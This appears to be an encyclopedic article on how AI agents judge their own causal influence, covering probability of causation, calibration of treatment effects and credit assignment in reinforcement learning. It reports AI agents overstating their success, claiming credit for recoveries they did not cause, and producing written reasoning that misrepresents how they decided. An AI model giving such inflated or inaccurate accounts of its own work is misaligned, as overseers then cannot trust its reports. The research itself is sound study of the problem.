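# How well AI agents judge their own causal influence on outcomes

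## What it means for an agent to judge its own influence

An AI agent is a language model, or another trained system, that carries out a task by taking actions in several steps and seeing their results. For example, a coding agent edits files and runs tests, and an operations agent reads logs and restarts servers. A run is one complete attempt at a task, from the first action to the final outcome. The agent chooses each action using a rule called its policy, which usually includes some randomness, so it may act differently in the same situation. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a run formally. At step k, the agent faces a state s_k, which consists of its instructions, its tools and the full history so far. It draws an action a_k from the policy π(· | s_k) and receives a result o_k from the environment. At the end, the whole run gets an outcome score y between 0 and 1.

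When the score is high, the agent may have caused the result, helped only a little, or had no effect. Agents act on a judgment about which of these happened, right or wrong, whenever they decide to try again, keep a note of what worked, or tell a supervisor what they achieved.

### Forecast, influence and cause

Suppose an agent looks after web services that sometimes stop responding. Within ten minutes, 90% of them recover if restarted and 80% recover if left alone. The agent restarts a service and it recovers. The restart raised the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points, to 90%. But even someone who knows both percentages exactly can give only a range for the probability that the restart caused this particular recovery.

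Statisticians make the same distinctions in medicine. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) discusses a patient, Juanita, and the cholesterol drug Lipitor. Forecasting whether she is likely to develop diabetes on the drug can be done with data on similar people who took it. Deciding whether she should take it requires two forecasts, one with the drug and one without. If she has already taken it for three years and developed diabetes, one can also ask whether the drug caused the diabetes. Both events are then known, and the uncertainty is about the relation between them.

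An agent's success forecast is its stated probability that a task will succeed or has succeeded. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports such forecasts for 100 software tasks, where each model judged finished patches written by an agent built on the same model. GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average forecast of 73% when 35% of the patches worked, Gemini 3 Pro gave 77% when 22% worked, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave 61% when 27% worked. These forecasts are badly calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities don't match the measured frequencies. The restart agent's 90% forecast is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't show how much the agent influenced the outcome, because a program that only watched the services could issue an equally well-calibrated forecast of 80%.

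On a bug-fixing task, an agent's success rate equals its influence if the alternative is to do nothing, because an untouched bug stays in the code and the success rate without the agent is zero. The two quantities differ when the desired outcome can occur without the agent.

The same forecast can support opposite actions, depending on which patients it was based on. In *2-Step Agent*, Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues (2026) describe a clinician whose software predicts that a cancer patient has two months to live. If the software was trained on patients who had minimal treatment, aggressive treatment may prolong the patient's life. If it was trained on patients who had already received the most aggressive treatment, palliative care is the better choice.

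### The comparison action

Causal influence is the difference an action makes to the probability of an outcome, compared with a named alternative, the comparison action:

influence = P(success if the agent takes the action) − P(success if the agent takes the comparison action)

An action's influence can be measured only against a specified alternative. Suppose restarting a service gives it a 90% chance of recovering in time, compared with 80% if the agent does nothing. Against doing nothing, the restart is worth +10 points. But if undoing the latest software update would have worked 95% of the time, the restart is worth −5 points against that alternative. An agent that reports "my restart improved the odds" is therefore right only if it is comparing the restart with doing nothing. "Doing nothing" also needs to be specified. If the agent's inaction would have set off an alarm, and an engineer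 would then have repaired the service in time in 97% of cases, the restart lowered the chance of recovery by 7 points.

Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, call the alternative to what was done the "counterfactual foil". Their example is Ann, who took two aspirins for a headache. She might instead have taken none, or three, or two paracetamol tablets, or gone to bed with a wet towel round her head, and comparing the two aspirins with each of these is a different causal question. The same issue arose in the Lipitor case, in which more than three thousand women sued the manufacturer. The court found no adequate evidence that doses of 10, 20 or 40 mg can cause diabetes, but left the matter open for 80 mg. Whether Juanita fell ill because she took 80 mg rather than nothing is therefore a separate question from whether she fell ill because she took 80 mg rather than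 40 mg.

Some philosophers build the comparison into causation itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* describes Hitchcock's view, that one thing *rather than another* causes an effect, and Schaffer's, which adds a contrast for the effect too. This second contrast matters when an agent claims to have caused a service's recovery. Nearly every service recovers eventually, so the claim needs to specify a time by which the service recovered.

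The standard approach in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, is to compare an action with the agent's usual policy. The difference in expected reward is called the advantage. The related problem of dividing credit for an outcome among the many actions of a run is called credit assignment.

### Whether this restart was needed

Suppose an experimenter flips a coin to decide whether to restart each failed service or do nothing, and one restarted service recovers. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity as the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the action, given that both occurred. In this example, it is the probability that the service would not have recovered without the restart.

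Nobody can observe this directly, because no single incident shows both outcomes. It helps to sort 100 failures by what each would do in either case. A restart might do harm, for instance by interrupting a repair already under way, so there are four kinds. The experiment fixes the totals, 90 recoveries with restarts and 80 without, but leaves room for quite different mixtures:

| What the failed service would do | If restarts never harm | If restarts harm as often as the data allow |
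|---|---|---|
| Recover with or without a restart | 80 | 70 |
| Recover only with a restart | 10 | 20 |
| Recover only without a restart | 0 | 10 |
| Stay down either way | 10 | 0 |
| **Recoveries if all get a restart** | 90 | 90 |
| **Recoveries if none do** | 80 | 80 |
| **Share of recoveries that needed the restart** | 10/90 = 0.11 | 20/90 = 0.22 |

Both mixtures fit the experiment perfectly. Ten million more coin flips would sharpen the 90 and the 80 and would do nothing to choose between the columns. For an action that chance assigns, Tian and Pearl's general result is

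max[0, P(y|x) − P(y|x′)] / P(y|x) ≤ PN ≤ min[P(y|x), P(y′|x′)] / P(y|x)

where PN is the probability of necessity, x is the restart, x′ its absence, y recovery and y′ continued failure. The lower limit holds because only 80 services would have recovered anyway, so at least 10 of the 90 recoveries are extra. The upper limit holds because only 20 services stay down when left alone, and a restart cannot rescue more than that. Tian and Pearl proved the bounds sharp: no cleverer analysis of the same data will narrow them. If restarts can never do harm, the range collapses to 0.11, but that is an assumption about how restarts work, which the two averages cannot confirm.

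The range depends heavily on how often things go right without help. In the aspirin trial that Dawid and colleagues imagine, 30% of headaches clear up with the drug and 12% without it. Aspirin's influence is 18 points, less than twice the restart's 10, yet the probability that it caused Ann's recovery is between 0.6 and 1. If most of the problems an agent fixes would have resolved anyway, it should claim credit for few of its successes.

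Knowing more about the individual case changes the answer. Suppose half the failures are mild and recover 98% of the time with a restart and 95% without, while the other half are severe and recover 82% of the time with a restart and 65% without. The overall averages are still 90% and 80%. The probability that the restart was needed is now between 0.03 and 0.05 for a mild failure that recovered, and between 0.21 and 0.43 for a severe one. Knowing the mechanism can also help, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how even an incomplete causal diagram can tighten the limits. But some uncertainty usually remains. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) makes this point about court cases, where even the best possible data on average effects give only a range for the probability in a single case.

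The phrase "the same case" also leaves open whether chance events in the imagined world without the restart turn out as they actually did or are drawn again. If they are drawn again, and nothing else distinguishes one incident from another, the answer is 0.2, the rate at which services left alone stay down. Dawid and Musio think that no context-free rule can settle what the two worlds should share, and they call the choice "a matter of imagination rather than science". Researchers face this choice in practice when they use replay, in which they restore a run to an earlier step, change the action and let the run continue.

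### When the agent chose the action

So far a coin flip has decided who got the restart, but agents choose their actions for reasons that may be related to the outcome. Tian and Pearl show how much this can matter with an invented lawsuit over whether a drug caused a death. In a randomised experiment, 16 of 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 of 1,000 die without it. This suggests that the drug caused about one in eight of the deaths among those who took it, if it never prevents a death. Among patients who decided for themselves whether to take the drug, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died.

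Together, the two sets of figures give a probability of necessity of exactly 1. Half the patients avoided the drug, so the 28 deaths per 1,000 non-users amount to 14 deaths per 1,000 patients overall, which equals the death rate expected if nobody took the drug. Everyone who would have died without the drug was therefore a non-user, and all the users who died would have lived without it. The usual reading of the experiment alone would put the probability at only one eighth.

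An agent and its human overseer may also reach different answers that are both reasonable. Dawid and colleagues note that an onlooker who sees Ann reach for the aspirin can infer that her headache is bad, whereas Ann already knew that. In the same way, an overseer who sees a restart in the log learns something about the state of the service.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a label assigned after reading a finished transcript cannot separate what caused a failure from what merely occurred alongside it. They call for an executed comparison, in which the same agent continues from the same restored state with only the suspected cause changed. Their subject is failure, but the same limit applies to transcripts that end in success, no matter how closely a human or the agent reads them.

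### Calibration of influence

It is often impossible to determine what caused a single success, but experiments can measure an action's influence, which is its average effect over many cases. An agent's estimates of its influence are calibrated if, across all the cases where it estimates that its action raises the chance of success by x, randomly withholding the action lowers the success rate by x.

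This definition comes from the statistics of treatment effects. Xu and Yadlowsky (2022), in *Calibration Error for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, write it as a calibration function,

γ(δ) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | predicted effect = δ]

where Y(1) and Y(0) are the outcomes a patient would have with and without treatment. The predictions are calibrated when γ(δ) = δ for every δ, and Xu and Yadlowsky's error measure is the average squared gap between the two. The simplest way to estimate it is to group the patients in a randomised trial by predicted effect and compare treated with untreated inside each group. Grouping requires an arbitrary choice of groups, which Sadatsafavi, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Non-parametric assessment of the calibration of individualized treatment effects*, avoid. They sort the patients by predicted effect and add up the prediction errors one after another. For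 a calibrated model the running total wanders around zero, and for a miscalibrated one it tends to drift away.

Suppose the restart agent estimates, in each of 400 incidents, that a restart would raise the chance of recovery by 40 percentage points. Evaluators allow the restart in 200 of them, picked at random, and block it in the rest. If 180 incidents recover with the restart and 160 without it, the measured effect is 10 points, so the agent overstated its influence by 30. The agent has to commit to its estimate before the random assignment, because an estimate made only after a restart succeeds has no counterpart among the blocked incidents.

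The test needs a lot of data for each value of x. With 200 incidents on each side, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points, and narrowing it to 2 points takes about 2,400 on each side. Xu and Yadlowsky describe the same problem in medicine, where researchers often size their trials to estimate one overall effect, which leaves few patients in each group.

An agent can forecast outcomes badly and still estimate its influence correctly, or forecast them well and get its influence wrong. Sadatsafavi and colleagues observe the first case in medical models. For example, an agent that predicts recovery in 70% of cases with a restart and 60% without may be wrong by 20 points in the same direction both times, yet exactly right about the difference. *Causal isotonic calibration for heterogeneous treatment effects* (van der Laan, Ulloa-Pérez and colleagues, 2023) describes the reverse failure, which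 is more misleading. An agent that restarts only the severe failures might learn from its own records that 82% of services recover after a restart and 95% without one. Both figures are perfectly calibrated forecasts for the cases they describe. Their difference suggests that a restart lowers the recovery rate by 13 points, but a restart actually raises it by 17 points for severe failures and 3 for mild ones.

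Calibration is also a weak standard because, as van der Laan and colleagues point out, a constant prediction can meet it. If the average effect is 10 points, an agent that answers "+10 points" for every failure is calibrated, but its answers don't help decide which failures most need a restart.

### Claiming too much and too little

An agent that takes credit for every recovery after a restart claims 90 successes in 100 incidents, but its restarts caused between 10 and 20 of those recoveries. Psychologists call overestimating one's influence the illusion of control, and test for it with outcomes that the person's actions do not affect. The agent that learned from its own records makes the opposite error by concluding that its restarts do harm when they help.

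An agent can also deny harm it caused. Of 100 services that get a restart, 10 stay down. The table above is consistent with anywhere from none to all 10 of them recovering if left alone, so the probability that the restart caused a given failure could be anywhere from 0 to 1. These averages therefore can't refute an agent's claim that the service would have stayed down anyway.

Harm of this kind occurs in real runs. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the model Qwen3-14B on simulated household tasks. At a chosen point, they split a run into two branches that started from the same state. In one branch, the surrounding software performed a refresh, an extra look at the environment, and the other continued without it. Because the model always chose its most probable next word, they could treat the branches as the two outcomes of one case, which researchers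 can never observe together in an ordinary experiment.

In 106 tasks where the model had correct information, the refresh turned 2 failures into successes and 6 successes into failures. When the model had an outdated observation, the refresh turned 17 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures. The net gain in that condition is 7 tasks, or 6.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval that includes zero. An agent that reported this average as its influence would be giving a fair estimate, but the average would not show the ten failures the agent caused.

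## How reinforcement learning separates an agent's effect from chance

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by making an action more likely when high reward follows it and less likely when low reward does. If chance also affects the reward, this can strengthen actions that contributed nothing. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) gives the example of two people who each pick their favourite numbers in a fair lottery, and one wins a million dollars. Both choices had the same expected reward, so the winner's choice deserves no more credit than the loser's.

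In a lottery this is obvious, but in a run of many steps it takes some definitions:

- The return, G, is the sum of the rewards in one run.
- The value of a situation, V(s), is the average return from that point on if the agent follows its usual policy.
- The action value, Q(s, a), is the average return if the agent takes action a now and follows its usual policy afterwards.
- The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better or worse action a is than the agent's usual behaviour in that situation.

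Suppose an agent chooses between action a, which succeeds 90% of the time, and action b, which succeeds 60% of the time. Success is worth 1 and failure 0. If the policy picks each action half the time, the value of the situation is 0.75. The advantage of a is +0.15 and that of b is −0.15.

Pan and Schölkopf treat the advantage as the causal effect of an action on the return. This is justified if s includes everything that influenced the agent's choice. When s is the same, actions then differ only because of the policy's random draw, just as a coin flip decided which services got a restart. If the choice also depended on something outside s, such as a warning that was never logged, comparing average returns can mislead, as it did for the patients who decided for themselves whether to take a drug.

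### Splitting a return into skill and luck

The decomposition is easiest to derive in an environment without randomness. There, an action leads to a known reward r_t and a known next situation s_{t+1}. Its action value is r_t + V(s_{t+1}), so its advantage is

A_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

When one adds up the advantages over a whole run, almost everything cancels, because the value of each intermediate situation appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. A finished run has no further value, which leaves

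A_0 + A_1 + … = G − V(s_0)

The return therefore equals the agent's average return plus the effects of its actions.

In a random environment the terms no longer cancel. The advantage contains the average value of the possible next situations, E[V(s′)], but the run moves to one particular situation. The mismatch at each step is

B_t = V(s_{t+1}) − E[V(s′) | s_t, a_t]

This is positive when things turned out better than they usually do after that action. Since A_t + B_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), including B_t makes the terms cancel again:

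G = V(s_0) + (A_0 + A_1 + …) + (B_0 + B_1 + …)

Pan and Schölkopf's full version also discounts later rewards, which changes the weights and not the argument.

One way to understand B_t is to imagine a second player, "nature", that picks the next situation after the agent acts, using the environment's fixed probabilities. The expected future return is E[V(s′)] before nature's move and V(s_{t+1}) after it. B_t is the change, so it is nature's advantage. The return is the average return plus the effects of the agent's actions (skill) and the effects of nature's moves (luck).

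The choice between a and b can end in four ways:

| Choice and result | Average return | Skill | Luck | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a succeeds | 0.75 | +0.15 | +0.10 | 1 |
| a fails | 0.75 | +0.15 | −0.90 | 0 |
| b succeeds | 0.75 | −0.15 | +0.40 | 1 |
| b fails | 0.75 | −0.15 | −0.60 | 0 |

If the agent picks b and succeeds, then 1 = 0.75 − 0.15 + 0.40, a success with negative skill. If it picks a and fails, then 0 = 0.75 + 0.15 − 0.90, a failure with positive skill. The skill term is an average effect that doesn't depend on the result, so a skill of −0.15 does not mean that b made the outcome worse in the run that succeeded.

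Real agents rarely see the whole situation. Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extend the result to partly observed environments by replacing s_t with h_t, the history of everything the agent has seen and done. Luck becomes

B_t = r_t + V(h_{t+1}) − Q(h_t, a_t)

It now covers surprises in the reward as well as in the next observation.

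This changes what counts as luck. In the earlier example, failed services recover 90% of the time with a restart and 80% without, or 82% and 65% if the failure is severe. An agent that can't tell how severe a failure is and restarts half the time has an average return of 0.85, so a restart has an advantage of 0.90 − 0.85 = +0.05. If the agent restarts a service and a diagnostic message then reveals that the failure is severe, the expected return drops from 0.90 to 0.82. If the service still recovers, the return is 1, which is the sum of the average return (0.85), the restart's advantage (+0.05), the change after the message (−0.08) and the change after the recovery (+0.18).

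The failure was already severe before the agent acted, but the −0.08 counts as bad luck because the agent could not have predicted the severity from its history. If the agent had known the severity from the start, the sum would be 1 = 0.735 + 0.085 + 0.18, and the same restart would count as more skillful. An overseer who knew the severity would therefore calculate a different split from the agent's.

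Calculating luck also requires an estimate of what else could have happened. Pan and Schölkopf train a network to fit the returns while requiring skill to average zero over the policy's choices and luck to average zero over the environment's possible responses. Enforcing the luck requirement takes the probabilities of those responses, so their agent also learns a compact model of the environment. On 47 Atari games, it performed about as well as Rainbow DQN, an established game-playing agent, with 10% of the data.

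### Skill compared with the agent's own habits

Suppose the agent always picks action b, which succeeds 60% of the time. The average return is then 0.60, and the advantage of b is zero. A success breaks down as 1 = 0.60 (average return) + 0 (advantage) + 0.40 (chance). If doing nothing would succeed only 10% of the time, b raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points, but the advantage doesn't show this effect because the average return already includes it.

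The advantage measures an action's influence relative to the agent's usual choices, not relative to doing nothing. If training teaches the agent to pick a 99% of the time, the average return rises to 0.897 and the advantage of a falls from +0.15 to +0.003, even though a works as well as before. The advantage averaged over the agent's own choices is always zero, however good the agent is.

There are ways to get back to a named comparison action. The average return is the same for every action in a situation, so it drops out when one advantage is subtracted from another:

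A(s, restart) − A(s, do nothing) = Q(s, restart) − Q(s, do nothing)

However, Q assumes that the agent returns to its usual policy at the next step. If it would simply restart the service a minute later, doing nothing now costs very little, and the restart appears to have almost no influence. To compare the agent with one that never acts, the advantages have to be calculated under a do-nothing policy. A known result, which Pan and Schölkopf derive from their decomposition, makes this possible. If μ is the agent's policy and π the do-nothing policy, then

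V^μ(s_0) = V^π(s_0) + the average sum of A^π over runs of μ

The last term is the agent's influence compared with never acting.

The choice of baseline can change which steps of a run get credit. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) analysed a 13-step run in a small grid world, where an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It divided the credit using Shapley values, a game-theory method that averages each action's contribution over all combinations of other actions that could be replaced with baseline actions. Credit was spread almost evenly when the baseline was random actions, since every step had to be right. When the baseline was a navigator that heads straight for the goal and ignores walls, picking up the key and unlocking the door still got credit, but the steps after the door got almost none because the navigator would have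 taken them too.

### One reward for the whole run

In practice, many training methods for language models do not separate the steps. REINFORCE, one of the simplest, gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response the same signal, according to the review *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). GRPO, a popular newer method, compares a response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt and gives every token the resulting score. This comparison corrects for the difficulty of the task, which all the responses share, but not for the luck of each attempt.

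The problem is worse for agents because their runs are long. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, cites a software-engineering set-up where runs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If one of those runs succeeds, a mistaken command on the third turn gets as much reinforcement as the edit that fixed the bug.

Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a girl, Alice, who plays soccer with children she has never met. Alice plays badly, but her teammate Megan turns out to be very good and scores the winning goal. An algorithm that rewards the result would make all of Alice's actions more likely, including her mistakes.

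Errors from single runs average out over many runs. Suppose the training signal is the return minus the average return of 0.75. Action b gets +0.25 when it succeeds and −0.75 when it fails, so its mean signal is 0.6 × 0.25 − 0.4 × 0.75 = −0.15, which equals its advantage. But in 60% of the runs where the agent picks b, training strengthens the worse action. After 100 such runs, the standard error of the mean signal is about 0.05, small enough to show that b is worse than average, which a single run cannot show. An action that has no effect gets a mean signal of zero, but training still strengthens it after every lucky run and weakens it after every unlucky one.

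The averaging works only while the agent keeps trying the alternatives. If it gives up on a good option after a few bad results, it gets no more data to correct the mistake. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports on language models trained on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options whose average rewards it doesn't know. The trained models lost less reward overall than the untrained model, but they settled on a choice sooner and more often stopped picking the best option altogether.

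Keeping the failures in the data also matters. Some methods train a model to predict which action came before a given return, then use it to predict the action that goes with a high return. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that this can fail even with infinite data. In its example, a safe action always returns 1, while one of two gambles returns 1 half the time and loses heavily otherwise, averaging −2.5. If the data contain each action equally often, this gamble accounts for a third of the runs that returned exactly 1. A model that imitates those runs takes the gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17.

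To fix this, they group runs by features that chance in the environment doesn't affect, such as the action taken, and label each run with its group's average return. In their gambling test, a model trained with these labels earned the maximum of 1.0, compared with −0.02 for a model that used each run's own return.

### Using hindsight

Other methods use the outcome to improve the estimate of what each action contributed. *Hindsight credit assignment* compares two probabilities: how likely the agent was to choose the action, and how likely it is that the agent had chosen it, given the result. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, define the credit factor

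c(a | s, G) = 1 − π(a | s) / h(a | s, G)

where π is the policy's probability of the action and h is the probability in hindsight. If the result is equally likely whatever the agent does, seeing it reveals nothing about the choice. The two probabilities are then equal and the credit is zero. If the action made the result more likely, h is larger than π and the credit is positive.

In the running example, the agent picks b half the time, but only 40% of its successes come from b (0.5 × 0.60 / 0.75). The credit factor for b after a success is therefore 1 − 0.5/0.4 = −0.25. The algorithm multiplies this factor by the return, so a successful b gets −0.25 and a failed b gets 0. The mean for b is 0.6 × (−0.25) = −0.15, which is again the advantage. Unlike a plain reward for the outcome, this signal never strengthens b after a lucky success.

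Harutyunyan and colleagues also apply the idea to situations the agent reaches during the run. If an action made no difference to whether the agent reached a later situation, the reward there doesn't count toward the action's credit. This removes noise from events that the action couldn't affect. But the hindsight probabilities have to be learned from many runs, and the method still compares the action with what the agent usually does. If the agent always picks b, both probabilities are 1 and b gets zero credit.

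*Counterfactual credit assignment*, the method of Mesnard and colleagues, is designed to estimate how lucky the agent was and adjust for it. Before the game, Alice would have expected her team to win half the time. Afterwards, she knows that Megan is a strong player and that the team would probably have won however Alice played. The method measures the return against this revised expectation, so Alice's actions get almost no credit.

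The method works only if the information used in hindsight does not depend on the action being judged. Megan's skill qualifies because Alice had no effect on it, but the final score does not, since Alice's play may have changed it. Mesnard and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the method gives the right answer on average and is no noisier than the usual advantage estimate. If the information does depend on the action, the revised expectation can predict the whole outcome, so the action gets no credit. The agent then learns as if chance controlled everything, which Mesnard and colleagues compare to "learned helplessness".

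Counterfactual credit assignment trains a second network to guess the action from the hindsight information, and penalises the first network when the guesses succeed, so that the information doesn't reveal the action. One test is a game with three rooms. Picking up a key in the first room earns nothing, but lets the agent open a door in the last room for 1 point. In the middle room, the agent can collect ten apples, worth a total of 10 points in some episodes and 100 in others, which makes the effect of the door's single point hard to detect. A standard algorithm needed about three billion steps before it opened the door 80% of the time, and counterfactual credit assignment learned much faster. In a simpler test, it did worse with almost no random noise than with more noise, because it attributed some of the agent's own effect to chance.

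The method can be applied to actions a and b if one assumes that each run has a hidden luck number between 0 and 1, where a succeeds below 0.9 and b succeeds below 0.6. When b succeeds, a would have succeeded too, so b gets zero credit. When b fails, a would have succeeded three times out of four, and b gets −0.5 in those cases and 0 otherwise. The credit that b gets under each approach is:

| Method | When b succeeds | When b fails (average) | Overall average |
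|---|---|---|---|
| Return minus the average return | +0.25 | −0.75 | −0.15 |
| Hindsight credit assignment | −0.25 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Counterfactual credit assignment | 0 | −0.375 | −0.15 |
| Advantage | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

All four are correct on average, but they differ even in the sign of the credit they give a single success. The counterfactual figure also depends on what we assume about luck. If the outcomes of a and b were independent, b would get an average credit of +0.05 for a success and −0.45 for a failure. As with the restarts, average success rates can't show which assumption is right.

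Li and colleagues built a test in which the correct answer is known. The first action leads to one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last action decides whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, the reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability whatever the agent does. Among the methods they compared, only the advantage and their own method gave the last action on the luck branch zero credit. But for an agent that acts at random, the advantage is the same for both branches because the average reward on each is 0.5, even though the right last action on the skill branch would give a reward of 1. Only their method gave the first action more credit for leading to the skill branch.

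They then trained agents on a version with 100 steps. Their method succeeded most often when noise was added to the rewards, because it compares the actual run with an imagined one that shares the same random events where possible. Without the noise, several older methods did as well or better.

### When an agent's own actions look like evidence

These methods all assign credit during training. An agent can also draw wrong conclusions while acting, if it treats its own choices as evidence about the world. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion. They imagine two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model is trained on records of the expert's choices to predict what happens. Every choice in those records leads to a prize, so the model correctly predicts that whichever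 box the expert opens will contain the prize.

Now the model has to choose a box itself, without knowing where the prize is. It picks one at random, so its real chance of success is 50%. But if it treats its own choice as evidence of the prize's location, as it does the expert's, it predicts a 100% chance of success. This is a mistake because the expert's choice depended on the location and the model's doesn't.

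Ortega and colleagues' solution is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. In the notation of causal inference, the model should use P(θ | do(a)) instead of P(θ | a), where θ is the hidden fact and do(a) means that something other than θ set the action. The action itself then does not change the probabilities of θ, and only its results count as evidence.

A five-armed bandit illustrates the difference. The best arm gives a reward 75% of the time and the others 25%. The model has learned from an expert who knows which arm is best and picks it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. At the start, every arm has a 20% chance of being the best. If the model picks arm 3 and treats this as an expert's choice, the probability it assigns to arm 3 being best rises to 60% before any reward arrives.

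Even failures then make the model more confident. A failed pull should divide the odds that arm 3 is best, compared with another arm, by three (0.25/0.75). But the choice has already multiplied those odds by six (0.6/0.1), so choosing arm 3 and failing doubles them.

In one of Ortega and colleagues' simulated runs, the model picked arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although arm 1 was the best. Arm 3 paid out 5 times and failed 14 times. Read correctly, these results favour arm 1 over arm 3 by 3⁹, or about 20,000 to one. But the model counted its own choices as evidence and reached odds of about 31 billion to one in favour of arm 3. Two of the three runs in which it did this settled on a wrong arm. When the model treated its actions as interventions, all three runs found the best arm.

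The same problem can affect language models, which continually read back their own output. When people write "the restart fixed the problem", the sentence often comes from an engineer who checked, so it is evidence that the restart worked. A model can produce the same sentence without checking, and nothing in the text shows the difference. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes a similar case, in which a model imitates a stock trader who has private information. Because the trader's purchases tend to come before a profit, the model, which lacks the information, learns to expect a profit from any purchase of its own.

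Ortega and colleagues expect this to have only a small effect when the agent's observations reveal most of the hidden facts, as a detailed error log might. Training on the agent's own runs should also help, since an agent that opens boxes at random will find a frog half the time.

Some behaviour of language models fits the theory. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 models bandit histories in which one action appeared up to 100 times. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, picked the most frequent action 96% of the time, even when its reward was low. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time. Schmied and colleagues think the habit comes from training on existing text, and found that reinforcement learning made the models explore more. But a model that just copied the most frequent action would behave the same way, so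 the experiment doesn't show that the small model had become more confident in that action.

### Habits that the policy creates

Training an agent on its own runs brings a different risk, because the policy determines which situations appear together. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) describes an office robot that fetches coffee by one route and makes photocopies in the printer room. During training, it was in the printer room only when someone wanted copies, so it learned to treat being in the room as a request for copies. When the usual route to the coffee machine is blocked, the robot goes through the printer room and comes back with an unwanted copy.

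Suau studies this in a corridor where an agent has to collect a key at one end and open a door at the other. The agent always starts near the key and nearly always has it by the time it reaches the door, so it can learn to move towards the door based on its location alone. If its policy picks the best action 90% of the time, it has the key on 99.9% of its visits to the last location. Its estimate that moving right from that location earns a reward is accurate for its normal runs but wrong if someone places it next to the door without the key.

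An agent with this habit also misjudges its own influence. It learns that the last move leads to success, but that move works only because of an earlier action the agent no longer tracks.

Training on advantages instead of raw action values can reduce the problem. Suau compared the two. For an agent that moves at random and estimates values from location alone, moving right at the door has an action value of 1 with the key and 0 without it. The corresponding advantages are +0.305 and −0.695. The rare mistake of arriving without the key therefore produces a strong signal with advantages but none with raw action values. In three small grid worlds, agents trained on advantages coped when Suau forced them off their usual path, while agents trained on action values did poorly.

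This benefit is easily lost. Many implementations of PPO, a widely used training algorithm, rescale the advantages in each batch of data, and in the corridor this alone brought the bad habit back. Suau designed the environments to expose the problem and makes no claim about more complex ones. Using advantages also doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn the true causes.

### From better behaviour to self-knowledge

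Even if training assigned credit perfectly, the agent would not necessarily be able to say how much influence it had. Training software calculates the credit and uses it to adjust the model's parameters, which changes how likely the model is to take each action. In GRPO, for example, the calculation takes place outside the model, which never receives the scores as text.

An agent's behaviour also reveals little about the size of its influence. If action a succeeds 90% of the time, the best policy is always to pick a, whether action b succeeds 60% or 89% of the time. Two perfectly trained agents could therefore behave identically even though choosing a over b raises the success rate by 30 percentage points for one and 1 point for the other.

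A model may still learn such quantities internally and be able to report them. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such information in gpt-oss-20b, which had to collect a key and reach a goal in a text-based grid. Before the model started reasoning, simple classifiers could read from its internal activations whether it had the key, with 100% accuracy in situations they had not seen in training. They could also recover some information about which positions the model preferred. But the model often failed to act on what it represented. In three failures that Okcu and colleagues examined, it correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and still chose to walk into it.

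The model's written reasoning was also an unreliable record of its decision. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the model to choose. In 753 decisions where the text clearly committed to an action, the forced choice had almost always settled before that commitment, typically about 520 tokens earlier.

Schmied and colleagues also found a gap between a model's words and its actions, but in their case the words were better. The model's written reasoning about a bandit problem was correct 87% of the time. Even when it was correct, the model usually chose the action with the best rewards so far instead of the one its reasoning supported. Reinforcement learning narrowed this gap by making the model act on its correct reasoning more often, but neither experiment required a model to estimate how much its action had changed the chance of success.

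Zhang proves that an agent cannot always tell from the records of its runs even whether it helped or did harm. Suppose a hidden switch is on half the time, the agent acts exactly when it is on, and every run succeeds. Two different worlds could produce these same records. In one, the action is essential when the switch is on and harmless when it is off, so acting raises the success rate by 50 percentage points on average. In the other, the action is unnecessary when the switch is on and would cause a failure when it is off, so acting lowers the success rate by 50 percentage points on average.

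The proof requires the action to depend on something missing from the record. An agent that chooses at random, based only on text it still has, can do better by comparing its different choices over many runs that share the same history. But agents often work from shortened histories or summaries of earlier steps, and an agent that always makes the same choice has nothing to compare. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call for running both actions from the same restored state and comparing the results. Zhang also proves that this comparison gives an unbiased estimate of the difference, provided that the two continuations otherwise follow the same rules.

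## Tests of perceived control over chance events

An agent may estimate its influence on an outcome even when it has no sound way to work it out. Psychologists have studied such estimates in people since the 1960s. In many of their tests, the participant has no influence on the outcome, so the experimenter knows how far off each estimate is. Several groups have since given language models versions of these tests.

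### Lottery tickets and lights

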